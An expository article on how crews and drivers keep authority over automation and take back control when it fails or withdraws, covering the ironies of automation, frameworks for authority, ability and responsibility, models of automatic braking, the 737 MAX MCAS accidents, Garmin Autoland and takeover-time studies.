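# Human Authority and Reliance on Automation in Crewed Systems When Automation Is Withdrawn

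## Crews, automation and the ways automation is withdrawn

People operate aircraft, ships, spacecraft and control rooms with automated equipment that warns them, advises them or does part of the work. Sometimes the equipment stops, and they have to carry on without it. For example, an airliner's autopilot may hold altitude and heading for three hours of cruise while the two pilots watch the instruments, answer the radio and plan the arrival. If it then disconnects, a warning sounds and a light comes on. One pilot suddenly has to start holding the aircraft level by hand, in thin air where it is easy to overcontrol, while the other has to start finding out what else has stopped working.

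When automation fails, the operator must detect the failure, understand the situation and its implications, and then take steps to recover (Gawron, 2019, *Automation in Aviation*). In the cruise example, detection is easy because US federal regulations require a visual and auditory warning to each pilot after an autopilot disengages (eCFR). Many other automated systems can stop assisting the operator without warning.

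A crewed system is a vehicle or plant that people run jointly with automated subsystems. Some are decision aids, which gather or interpret information, give warnings, or recommend actions, but leave the decision to a person. Others, such as autopilots, carry out actions themselves.

In supervisory control, automation does the routine task, and people set its goals, watch it run and step in when something goes wrong. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a simulation of this kind of work. Software keeps the oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity of a space capsule within limits, and the operator leaves them alone until a fault occurs, such as a stuck valve or a broken sensor. A master alarm then lights up, and the operator has to find the cause, order the right repair, and control the affected subsystem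 by hand for the 60 seconds that the repair takes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has traditionally certified autopilots as conveniences that reduce the crew's workload but leave the crew responsible for the flight path, even while it is only supervising.

### Stages, levels and degree of automation

Automation can do part or all of a task. The most widely used scheme for describing how much it does comes from Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who in 2000 divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. Collision avoidance in a modern airliner involves all four stages.

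TCAS, the traffic collision avoidance system, acquires information by querying the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply by radio, and it shows those aircraft on a display. It analyses the information by projecting the current flight paths forward. If another aircraft looks like a threat, TCAS issues a "traffic advisory", which alerts the pilots but doesn't recommend a manoeuvre. If the threat grows, TCAS selects an action, such as climb, descend or level off, and issues it as a "resolution advisory". A green band on the vertical speed scale shows the rate to fly. On many aircraft the pilot then carries out the action by hand.

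Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* describes a function that automates this last stage as well. The autopilot aims for a vertical speed 200 feet per minute inside the green band, and once the other aircraft is clear, it returns toward the altitude the crew had selected. According to Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023), the crew monitors this and informs air traffic control. Airbus added the function because pilots often flew the manoeuvre badly. In a 2021 study by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, crews responded correctly to only 58.7% of resolution advisories.

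The "level" of automation is how much the machine does within a stage. At the analysis stage, a pilot using a traffic display with no alerts must judge which symbol is dangerous, whereas a traffic advisory identifies it. At the selection stage, the green band gives the pilot a range of vertical speeds to choose from. The flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the pilot's main display, narrows that range to a single target, even if the pilot is still moving the stick.

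Degree of automation combines stages and levels. As Manzey and colleagues explain, the degree rises when a system does more within a stage and when it takes on later stages. TCAS with the autopilot flying the manoeuvre therefore has a higher degree than TCAS that only recommends one, which has a higher degree than traffic advisories alone. This is a ranking without units, and some systems cannot be ranked against each other. For example, one aid might analyse traffic very well and recommend nothing, while another analyses it crudely and displays "climb". Early and late stages have no common scale, so neither aid can be called more automated.

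Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divide the task differently, into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and assign each function to the person, the computer or both. The distinction between generating options and selecting one matters with TCAS, which does both at once, so the pilot sees the chosen manoeuvre but never the rejected ones. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators in industrial settings, doubt that any model built on stages of human information processing describes how people behave in complex systems. Their warning seems fair. The stages are useful for describing what the machine does, but experiments are needed to find out how well people cope once it stops.

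### Forms of withdrawal

Withdrawal of automation means any reduction or end of automated support during operation, whatever the cause. The simplest form is an announced failure, as in the cruise example, in which the automation stops and the crew gets a signal. The pilots know immediately that they have lost the automation, but they often don't know why.

Some failures give no signal. TCAS can detect only aircraft whose transponders reply, so if another aircraft's transponder has stopped working, the display looks the same as it would if the sky were empty. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper mainly about industrial control rooms, points out that automation can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it, so that the readings stay normal until the fault is beyond control. The paper advises designers that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

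Automation may also hand back the task or stop when conditions exceed its design limits, even if nothing is broken. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* describes an automatic system that steers an aircraft away from the ground when a crash is imminent. If the system cannot verify the data on the aircraft's attitude (its pitch and bank), it inhibits itself, because a wrong manoeuvre could fly the aircraft into the ground. Similarly, a car may prompt its driver to take the wheel when its cameras lose the lane markings, although the prompt gives the driver some notice.

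When automation is only partly lost, some functions stop, others continue, and the system drops to a lower mode. A mode is a setting that determines how the system behaves and what it will do next. For example, if a resolution advisory sounds and the autopilot's TCAS mode does not engage, Airbus' procedure is for the pilot to disconnect the autopilot, switch off the flight director and fly the green band by hand. TCAS still detects, analyses and recommends, and only automatic execution is lost. A crew can miss a change like this because so much still works. The US rule on flight guidance therefore requires indications of the current mode, of any armed modes (those set to engage when a condition arises), and of transitions and reversions. The position of a selector switch does not count as an indication, because it shows what the pilot selected, which may not be what the system is doing.

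Finally, the crew can disconnect the automation on purpose, which has one advantage over the other forms of withdrawal: the person taking over has chosen to do so. The *Flight guidance system* rule in the Code of Federal Regulations requires quick-disengagement controls for the autopilot on both control wheels, and for the autothrust on the thrust levers. Disconnecting is sometimes the standard procedure, as when IATA, the airlines' trade association, advises crews to disengage the autopilot and follow a resolution advisory smoothly and promptly. On an Airbus with the automatic function, the crew may leave the autopilot on, and in an analysis of more than 130,000 A350 and A380 flights, Airbus found that crews did so in 91% of resolution advisories. Pilots who fly both kinds of aircraft therefore have to check the mode display to know whether to disconnect the autopilot or leave it on and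 monitor it.

These forms can overlap. A partial loss may be silent, and so may a shutdown at a design limit.

### What counts as an automation failure

Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson argued in 2024 that the term "automation failure", which in everyday use suggests a broken part, covers several different problems, and they proposed a taxonomy to separate them. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) summarises the taxonomy. Elementary failures are isolated failures of automation or its components, while systemic failures arise in the interplay of equipment, logic and functions. A third group covers breakdowns in the interaction between automation and its user. Human and organisational slips form a separate category.

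The collision-avoidance example shows how these kinds of failure differ. A loss of power to the TCAS computer is an elementary failure. A mild systemic problem occurs when an aircraft climbs toward its assigned altitude with another aircraft just above. The autopilot is about to level off, but the TCAS logic projects the current climb forward and issues an unnecessary advisory, even though both systems are working as designed. An interaction breakdown would be a pilot who wrongly believes the TCAS mode is armed and waits for the autopilot to fly the manoeuvre. A slip would be a pilot accidentally disconnecting the autopilot, or an airline never teaching its crews the manual procedure.

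These events need different remedies. Airbus addressed the unnecessary advisory by making the autopilot reduce its climb rate earlier when traffic is nearby; a backup power supply would not have helped. The pilot who misread the mode needs a clearer display and perhaps better training. Grouping all these events as "automation failure" to measure how well crews cope would average results across different problems.

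Van Paassen and colleagues think the taxonomy sorts failures by their visible symptoms, and they offer a complementary one based on mechanism. Its four classes are basic failure of a device, design-induced failure, poor coordination with people or other machines, and systemic failure among multiple automated functions. Their example of design-induced failure is a device on the Boeing 737 MAX that opened the cockpit door when cabin pressure failed. The device worked, but the cockpit door slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it. They also observe that operators see any loss of support as a failure of the automation, even if an engineer would blame a sensor.

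Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, argues that human factors specialists should worry less about classifying failures and more about how the interface shows the automation's state, since automation that performs as designed can still lead to a safety event. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, takes a broader view and places failures within a system of multiple people and machines. The operators' view is the practical one for a crew in flight, because the pilots have lost the help whether or not the automation performed as designed, but someone who has to prevent a recurrence needs the finer categories of failure.

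### Situation awareness and being out of the loop

Whether a crew copes depends partly on what it knew just before the automation stopped. In the 1980s, the engineer Mica Endsley defined situation awareness as perceiving what matters, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A pilot may see another aircraft's symbol on the traffic display, understand that it is climbing toward the same altitude, and anticipate that the two aircraft will meet within a minute. A pilot can also see the symbol without understanding or anticipating any of this. The automation is part of the situation, so a pilot who does not know which mode is active also lacks situation awareness.

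An operator is out of the loop when they are no longer following the task closely enough to resume it promptly and correctly. The loop is the cycle of perceiving, acting and seeing the result, which someone flying by hand goes through continuously. Manzey and colleagues describe "out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity" as a loss of both situation awareness and manual skill. These losses can occur separately and over different periods. A highly skilled pilot can lose track of the situation in a few minutes, while months without flying by hand can erode the manual skill of even a pilot who is watching everything closely.

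Rebuilding awareness takes time too. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over from automation in a hurry has no time to do this and acts on very little information.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's larger argument underlies much of the later research. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, describe an irony in her sense as a solution that increases a problem rather than reducing it. The designer regards the human operator as unreliable and tries to remove the operator. But the operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer cannot think how to automate. Automation takes away the easy parts of the job and leaves the harder ones, and the operator now gets less practice at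 them.

She divided the work left to operators into monitoring and taking over. She argued that taking over requires manual skill. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may now be inexperienced. Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people easily retrieve only what they use often. Operators also tend to have to take over when something is wrong with the process, which is when they need more skill than usual.

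Monitoring is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms stop working. A deeper difficulty is that if designers gave a decision to a computer because human judgement was not good enough, a human has no clear basis for checking it, which is why Bainbridge called this an impossible task.

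Where a process is simple and cheap to stop, she would have the automation shut it down. An aircraft in flight cannot be shut down, so a person or a machine has to keep it stable. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. For slower failures, people could gain time with responses they had practised often on a realistic simulator. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may therefore need the most spending on training.

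Bainbridge's 1983 paper is mostly reasoning, supported by other people's studies, and one of its claims could not be tested at the time. Most of the people then monitoring automated plants had learned to run them by hand. Bainbridge suspected that the new systems depended on those skills, which later generations of operators would not have.

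## Who may decide: authority, ability and responsibility

The operators Bainbridge described were responsible for a process that a computer ran. Similarly, an airline captain is responsible for the flight while the autopilot moves the controls, and a designer decided years earlier which of the two can overrule the other. Hardly anyone notices this arrangement while everything works, but it determines who can act when the automation stops or does something wrong.

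### Four things that should match

Researchers working on highly automated cars in Europe developed a framework for such arrangements that fits aircraft equally well. Two of its four terms are control and ability. Control means steering the situation by perceiving it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Ability means having what control requires, including skill, information, time, tools and people. A highly skilled pilot who has two seconds to deal with a problem that takes five seconds to understand lacks ability in this sense.

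Authority is what someone is permitted to do, and it has two levels. Control authority is permission to do the task, and change authority is permission to change who does it. When the first officer is flying, the first officer has control authority, but the captain has change authority and can take over at any moment. An autopilot typically has control authority over altitude and heading and very little change authority. It may disconnect when it reaches a limit, but it cannot take control from a pilot who is flying by hand.

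Responsibility means being assigned a duty beforehand and having to account for the outcome afterwards. A court may then divide the blame among the operator, the employer and the manufacturer.

The researchers link these terms with the rule that responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability. It would be unfair to hold people responsible for something they had no authority to influence, and unwise to give them authority to do something they cannot do. "Exceed" here refers to a comparison between portions of a task, which have no units of measurement.

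Designers, airlines and regulators fix responsibility and authority in advance, in manuals and in software, but a person's ability changes from minute to minute, so withdrawing automation can break the rule in an instant. In the example of the airliner in cruise, the pilots have a monitoring task they can manage until the autopilot disconnects. They then have full control of the flight path, for which they were responsible all along. Before they can fly the aircraft well, they have to find out its attitude and speed, and whether the instruments that show these still work. Until they do, they have both permission and a duty to do something they cannot yet do well, although nobody has made a mistake or changed a rule. How long this lasts depends on how control passes back to them.

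A silent withdrawal is worse, because the pilots don't know that the task is now theirs. If the autopilot drops to a mode that leaves altitude to the pilots, but they think it is still holding altitude, nobody is controlling altitude. The researchers call this a control deficit. The opposite is a control surplus, in which person and machine both steer and work against each other. The researchers consider the deficit more dangerous in cars, because a surplus is fairly easy to resolve by giving the driver more control.

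They also built the rule into test vehicles in a European project called HAVEit. When a sensor degraded, the car's most automated mode disappeared from the driver's options, so the machine's authority shrank along with its ability. When a collision was so close that no driver could react in time, the car gained the authority to take control and brake. The driver could still override it, even though the car had intervened because the driver was too slow. The designers knew this broke their own rule, but they accepted it because the law at the time required that drivers always be able to override the automation.

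### Answering for what the automation does

The rule can also fail in routine operation, when a person is responsible for what a machine decides. Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies* examined this for NASA using a computer simulation of an airliner descending into Los Angeles. Pilots nearly always have formal authority to overrule their automation, but that authority is worth little if they lack the knowledge or time to check what the automation is doing. In 2001 Amy Pritchett, who studied alerting systems, described people in this position as "cognitively railroaded" into following the machine's output.

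Johnson counts the resources needed for a task as part of authority, while the car researchers count them as part of ability. Much of what Johnson calls a mismatch between authority and responsibility would therefore be a lack of ability in their terms, though the practical problem is the same.

The simulation compared four ways of dividing the work. For each one, Johnson counted the functions that the automation performed while the pilot remained responsible for the result.

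| Division of work | What the pilot does | Functions the automation performs and the pilot answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | Supervises, while the automation receives air traffic instructions directly | Vertical profile, waypoints, communication with controllers |
| Mostly automated | Receives the instructions and programs the flight management computer | Vertical profile, waypoints |
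| Mixed | Sets the vertical targets, while the computer steers the route | Waypoints |
| Mostly manual | Sets all the autopilot's targets | None |

The "none" in the last row depends on Johnson's assumption that a certified autopilot is itself responsible for holding heading, airspeed and vertical speed. A machine cannot be held responsible for anything, although its manufacturer can. If the pilot is responsible for those three functions too, every row gains three mismatches and the order of the rows stays the same.

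Each mismatch creates work, because a pilot who is responsible for the active waypoint has to keep confirming that it is the right one. The simulated pilots made these checks when they were working to a plan, but dropped them when they were only reacting to whatever was most conspicuous or when Johnson tightly limited how many tasks they could handle at once. Under pressure, then, they first dropped the checks that let a responsible person exercise any authority. This evidence is limited because the pilots were software and the modellers had given most monitoring a low priority to begin with, so the result partly reflects their assumption. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether real crews drop the same checks.

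Handing more functions to the automation did not always reduce the pilot's work. With no limit on tasks, the simulated pilot performed about 773 actions per flight in the mostly manual arrangement, 902 in the mixed one and 543 in the highly automated one. The mixed arrangement combined the button-pressing of manual operation with the monitoring of automated operation.

Two of the simulated flights show why no fixed division of authority matches ability in every situation. In one, the controller kept the aircraft high for too long and then cleared it to descend. The aircraft broke more altitude and speed restrictions under the more automated arrangements, because the flight management computer stayed within a programmed rate of descent, while a pilot setting the targets could command a steeper one. In the other, an unexpected tailwind required constant small corrections, and the computer did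 better than the pilot.

### The case for keeping people in command

If ability shifts like this, someone must have the final say on who acts. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a set of design guidelines written at NASA, Billings (1991) argued that it should be the pilot, because the pilot in command bears ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight. US regulations give the pilot essentially unlimited authority to meet that responsibility. If automation takes away some of this authority, the pilot is still responsible for decisions they can no longer make.

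To be in command, pilots must be involved in the operation, and to be involved they must be informed about it. They must also be able to monitor the automation, so it must behave predictably, because pilots cannot spot abnormal behaviour unless they know what is normal. Billings adds that the automation should monitor the pilots as well, because people also fail unpredictably.

The argument for human authority also rests on ability. Aircraft sometimes fail in ways that no designer foresaw, as when an engine of a United Airlines DC-10 failed catastrophically in 1989 and the crew brought the aircraft to Sioux City. People can pick a signal out of noise, reason under uncertainty and use analogies when they have no relevant experience. Billings thought that computers could do this only in narrow, well-understood domains. That was a judgement about the computers of 1991, and technical progress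 could weaken this part of the argument more than any other, but the argument from responsibility does not depend on it.

Billings calls automation "insubordinate" if it can make a difficult situation worse without the pilot's agreement. Some electronic engine controllers of the time cut an engine to idle when they detected it turning too fast, whether or not the other engines were running, and the pilot could not disable this function. An older example is automatic feathering, which turns the propeller blades of a failed engine edge-on to the airflow to reduce drag. It helped pilots in the critical moments after takeoff, but it acted without notifying them first, and several accidents followed when it shut down working engines.

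One remedy is what Billings calls management by consent, in which the automation carries out each phase of the flight by itself but needs the pilot's agreement before starting the next. The Airbus A320, for example, would not begin a programmed descent from cruise until the pilot took an enabling action. The automation has control authority, while the pilot keeps change authority. A pilot who approves every change by reflex is not really exercising that authority, and Billings admitted that nobody yet knew how to prevent consent from becoming perfunctory.

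Billings accepted that there might be exceptions to the principle, writing that designers should not take away the pilot's power to exceed normal operating limits "without truly compelling reasons". In two cases, pilots of twin-engine airliners shut off the fuel to both engines shortly after takeoff, thinking they were operating the engine controllers. Billings asked whether some pilot actions should require confirmation, or whether the automation should block them.

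### When there is no time to ask

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) argue in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* that a machine must sometimes take authority without asking, as when a car ahead brakes hard while the driver behind is looking at a phone. They point out that people have limited capabilities, and that it makes little sense to hold someone responsible for an emergency that left no time to respond, merely because a rule gave that person all the authority.

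Before the car's computer sounds a warning or applies the brakes, it has to classify the traffic as unsafe and then detect that the driver isn't braking. When the traffic is unsafe, the computer classifies it correctly with probability h, or P("unsafe"|unsafe), where the quotation marks distinguish what the computer reports from what is true. When the driver isn't braking, the computer detects this with probability m, or P("no action"|no action). Inagaki and Sheridan assume that these two functions fail independently, so the computer gets both right with probability h·m.

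If the computer brakes, that is enough to prevent the accident, because they also assume that the brakes work whenever it applies them. If it only warns, the driver still has to respond properly and in time. Call the probability of this r. Then:

- Prevention by warning = h·m·r
- Prevention by automatic braking = h·m

Since r cannot be greater than 1, automatic braking is always at least as good as a warning at preventing this accident. With the invented values h = 0.95, m = 0.98 and r = 0.7, a warning prevents the accident with probability 0.65 and automatic braking with probability 0.93. In a thousand such emergencies, braking would prevent about 280 more accidents.

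So far the result is close to a tautology, because removing a fallible step from a chain can only improve it. The main objection to automatic braking is that it may brake when the traffic is safe. Let f be P("unsafe"|safe), the probability that the computer classifies safe traffic as unsafe. When the traffic is safe and the driver is rightly not braking, the computer intervenes wrongly with probability f·m, whether it warns or brakes. A needless warning is annoying and may lead the driver to distrust the system, but needless hard braking may cause the car behind to run into this one.

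Inagaki and Sheridan discuss these consequences in words and do not put a price on them. The following is an extension of their model. Let L be the loss from an accident, Ca the cost of a false action and Cw the cost of a false warning. Compared with warning, acting avoids an expected loss of P(unsafe, no action)·h·m·(1−r)·L, which covers the accidents that happen because drivers don't respond. It adds an expected cost of P(safe, no action)·f·m·(Ca−Cw). The factor m appears in both and cancels, so acting is better when:

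P(unsafe, no action)·h·(1−r)·L > P(safe, no action)·f·(Ca−Cw)

This assumes that when the driver is already acting, unneeded support is equally harmful either way. The assumption matters fairly little for braking, because a car can easily sense whether its driver is pressing the brake. The computer will therefore rarely give unneeded support, and when it does, the driver may only notice somewhat stronger braking than expected.

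Suppose that in the invented example there are 10,000 safe moments for every unsafe one in which the driver isn't braking, and that f is one in a thousand. Acting is then better if the harm from an accident is more than about 35 times the extra harm from a false braking, which seems likely where lives are at stake. If drivers responded to 95% of warnings instead of 70%, the threshold would rise to about 210. If they still responded to 70% but the computer made ten times as many false classifications, it would be about 350. Machine authority is therefore easiest to justify where people respond badly to warnings and sensors work well, so a designer needs to measure both.

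The computer can reduce f by waiting for more data, but a later warning leaves the driver less time, which lowers r. Waiting therefore tends to favour automatic action, provided the car still has enough distance to stop.

Most of Billings's position probably survives Inagaki and Sheridan's argument, at least for the situations Billings chiefly had in mind. Inagaki and Sheridan analyse a hazard that a designer has foreseen and for which an engineer could estimate h and f. Nobody has such estimates for a failure that nobody imagined, like the one on the DC-10. Billings also agreed that automation is necessary for tasks too urgent for people to perform effectively. They still disagree seriously about urgent hazards, for which Inagaki and Sheridan reject the general claim that the human must always have final authority.

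### Limits that a person can push through

A designer who gives a machine authority must also decide whether the person can take it back. Designers of airliners with electronic flight controls face this choice. Computers sit between the pilot's controls and the moving surfaces on the wings and tail, and they can keep the aircraft within limits such as a maximum bank angle, a function called flight envelope protection.

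Airbus gave the A320 hard limits. However far the pilot moves the stick, the computers limit the aircraft's bank, pitch and angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. The pilot can exceed these limits only by switching off parts of the flight control system or by flying in conditions where the protection is inactive. The McDonnell Douglas MD-11 had soft limits, which a pilot could override by applying extra force. Boeing later used soft limits on the 777, whose control wheel resists when the pilot banks too steeply, though the pilot can overcome the resistance by continuing to push.

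The argument for a hard limit is that a frightened pilot can pull the stick all the way back to avoid a mountain without stalling the aircraft. Billings preferred soft limits, because a hard limit gives the designer ultimate command while the pilot remains responsible for the flight. His evidence was a handful of emergencies. In one, the crew of a modern wide-body aircraft had to bank abruptly to 50 degrees to avoid a collision. In several others, pilots exceeded the permitted structural loads and in nearly all cases recovered the aircraft, though with damage. The first example is weak, because an A320 pilot can bank to 67 degrees. The structural cases are better evidence, since a hard load limit would have prevented those manoeuvres. But Billings acknowledged that such emergencies are too rare to settle the question empirically, and they need to be weighed against cases in which pilots lost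 control by exceeding a limit.

Inagaki and Sheridan consider the same choice for a driver who is about to change lanes while a faster car approaches from behind in the next lane. The computer infers the driver's intention, for instance from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then checks the traffic. It can warn the driver, apply soft protection, which makes the steering wheel stiffer, or apply hard protection, which ignores the driver's steering for a while.

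Let d be the probability that the computer detects a lane change the driver intends and h, as before, the probability that it recognises unsafe traffic. Hard protection prevents the collision with probability d·h. Soft protection prevents it with probability d·h·b, where b is the probability that the driver abandons the lane change when they feel the resistance. With invented values of d = 0.9, h = 0.95 and b = 0.8, the probability of preventing the collision is 0.86 for hard protection and 0.68 for soft.

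When the next lane is clear, hard and soft protection intervene wrongly equally often. Hard protection then prevents a safe lane change, while soft protection lets the driver make it by pushing harder. Soft protection thus makes a wrong intervention less harmful, but it does so by relying on the driver, who can also make mistakes. Which is better depends on how often the computer is wrong. It will be wrong more often here than in the braking case, because reading an intention from mirror glances is harder than sensing a foot on the brake. Some of these errors go unnoticed, though. If the computer stiffens the wheel without an alert when the driver doesn't intend to turn it, the driver feels nothing, whereas a needless warning would be audible.

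Drivers distinguish between a machine that acts for them and one that blocks their actions. In simulator experiments that Inagaki and two colleagues published in 2007 and 2008, warnings failed to prevent accidents when drivers disregarded them. The drivers readily accepted automatic braking, but they did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes, even though it prevented more accidents than warnings did. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want. Drivers would probably resist a real system more, because the computer in these experiments never made an error.

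### An authority the crew did not know about

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automated function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could move the aircraft's nose down against the pilot's wishes. MCAS adjusted the horizontal stabiliser, the tail surface that pilots trim to avoid holding constant pressure on the control column. Boeing added MCAS so that the MAX would feel and pitch like the previous generation of 737.

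Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* how MCAS, an automatic trim system, changed the pilots' means of overriding the trim. Pilots can move the stabiliser with an electric motor, using thumb switches on the control column, or by hand, with a wheel connected to the tail by cables. The autopilot and another automatic system also use the motor. If either pushes the nose down by mistake, the pilot can pull back on the column, and a switch under the cockpit floor stops the motor. MCAS was meant to operate while the pilot was pulling back, so the design disabled that switch whenever MCAS was active. Pulling back therefore stopped the other two systems but not MCAS, and the pilots could not tell which system was moving the trim.

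The crew of Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, did not know that MCAS existed. PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds* reports that the Indonesian investigators said neither the flight manual nor the training included it. They also found that MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. That sensor gave false readings from takeoff, and the captain's column shook continuously to warn of a stall that was not happening. MCAS became active when the crew retracted the flaps. In the braking model's terms, the false readings had raised f almost to 1 and kept it there, so MCAS made a long series of false interventions.

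The captain countered it 21 times with the thumb switches and kept the aircraft flying. He never mentioned the trim aloud, and Barshi and colleagues suggest that he may not have been fully conscious of what he was doing. He then asked the first officer to take the controls. The first officer now had the authority to fly the aircraft but lacked the information about the trim needed to keep it flying, did not trim enough, and lost control.

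Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed the following March, killing all 157 people on board, according to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2019). This crew had at least been told about MCAS. After the first accident, regulators ordered airlines to pass on written instructions from Boeing but did not require formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The instructions covered the switches that cut out the electric trim motor and so stop MCAS from moving the stabiliser.

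The cut-out switches worked. A timeline from BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, shows a second automatic nose-down command at 05:40:22 and a third about 20 seconds later. The third did not move the stabiliser because the crew had cut out the motor. But the cut-out also disabled the pilots' thumb switches, so they could move the stabiliser, which was still trimmed nose-down, only with the hand wheel. The Ethiopian inquiry called the forces needed to trim by hand "unbearable", FlightGlobal reports. The captain then said "Put them up", apparently meaning the cut-out switches. The inquiry thought the crew was most likely looking for another way to relieve the force. Restoring electric trim also restored MCAS, whose fourth nose-down command put the aircraft into its final dive.

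The crew had taken authority back from the automation but lacked the ability to use it. Investigators disagree about why. The preliminary report left open whether the pilots did not know how to use the wheel or could not move it because of the aircraft's high speed, according to AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance*. The US National Transportation Safety Board argued that if the pilots had first trimmed the nose up with the thumb switches, as expected under Boeing's procedure, the forces on the column would have stayed manageable even after the cut-out, according to AIN (2022). It also wanted the inquiry to examine whether the crew understood how airspeed affects those forces. BEA (2023) accepted the Ethiopian findings on MCAS but asked for more analysis of the crew's performance, especially before MCAS became active.

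These positions are easier to reconcile than they seem. The American argument implies that the manual task was feasible if the crew switched off the automation while the aircraft was roughly in trim, whereas the Ethiopian account describes the same task after the crew had switched it off with the aircraft badly out of trim. A procedure that ends with switching off the automation therefore has to specify the condition in which the crew should do so, and the crew has to be able to reach that condition while a stall warning is shaking the controls.

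### Pilots who left the machine in charge

Garmin's Autoland can take over a small aircraft, choose an airport and land there. Garmin designed it for incapacitated pilots, and an accident in which a crew lost consciousness from lack of oxygen directly inspired it, according to The Air Current. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button. It can also start by itself, for instance after another Garmin function has been bringing the aircraft down for some time because the cabin pressure is low. Autoland therefore has the change authority that Billings was reluctant to give a machine, for use when the pilot may have no ability left to fly.

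Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on December 20, 2025. Two pilots were flying a Beechcraft King Air from Aspen, Colorado, without passengers, when the cabin rapidly lost pressure as they climbed through 23,000 feet. Autoland engaged automatically, flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed it safely. Its automated messages indicated that the pilots were incapacitated, but AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that they were conscious and had deliberately left the system in control. Their company, Buffalo River Aviation, called this a "conservative judgment".

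That explanation comes from the operator. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025) quotes an FAA statement that confirms only that the pilot lost contact with air traffic control and that the system activated. If the operator's account is right, the system's assessment of the pilots was wrong, but its intervention was still useful. The pilots had the authority to take the aircraft back but were not obliged to use it.

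Their decision to leave Autoland engaged looks sensible because lack of oxygen impairs judgement, including a pilot's judgement of how impaired he or she is. The rule that authority should not exceed ability requires someone to assess that ability, and pilots are poorly placed to assess their own after a loss of cabin pressure. The computer could measure the cabin pressure but not the state of the pilots, so it treated them as incapacitated. If they had taken over, they would have been relying on their own estimate of their fitness to fly, which could have been wrong.

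## How control passes back to the crew

The King Air pilots could leave the flying to Autoland. Most crews cannot do this, because the automation has stopped or is about to, and a person has to resume its task. This takeover starts before the person touches any control and continues for some time afterwards.

### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway while the driver reads on a tablet. Roadworks hide the lane markings from the cameras, so the driver needs to take over. If the software doesn't detect that it has reached its limit, it gives no prompt, and the driver has to notice the car drifting. If it does detect the limit, the driver still has to notice the prompt, which is easy to miss if it is only a message on a screen.

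The driver then has to shift attention to the road and free both hands, but may first look at the warning message or finish the sentence on the tablet. Next, the driver has to work out which lane is closed, how fast the car is going and whether another car is alongside. A driver who has worked out only part of this may choose an action that ignores the rest, such as steering away from the cones and into the next car. The first control input can be too hard or too weak. Finally, the driver has to stabilise the car, which may swing from side to side after an overcorrection.

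The steps can overlap or come in a different order. A startled driver may grab the wheel before understanding the situation, while one already watching the road may understand it fully before touching the wheel. Shi and Bengler (2022), in *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities’ Characteristics on Takeover Performance*, explain this with a psychological theory of task switching. A driver listening to music can also watch the traffic, and so do some of the work of the takeover in advance, which a driver playing Tetris cannot do.

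The time available for a takeover runs from the prompt until the car reaches the obstacle or the automation reaches its limit. It depends on the car's speed and on how far ahead its sensors can detect trouble. The time needed depends on the driver and the traffic. A takeover is safe only if the time needed is shorter than the time available, but experiments rarely measure all of the time needed. The usual measure, takeover time, ends at the driver's first control input and leaves out the time needed to stabilise the car afterwards.

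### How long drivers take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The studies covered partial automation, in which the driver must keep watching the road, and higher levels, in which the driver may do something else until the car prompts them to take over. Takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

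Much of this range comes from how much time the drivers had. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, gives average takeover times for the four most common time budgets:

| Time available (seconds) | Average takeover time (seconds) | Time left over (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.14 | 1.86 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.95 |
| 6 | 2.69 | 3.31 |
| 7 | 3.04 | 3.96 |

Drivers take longer to resume control when they have more time, probably because they use some of it to check the mirrors and adjust their seating position. Takeover times therefore reflect drivers' choices as well as their abilities. The longest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had no reason to hurry.

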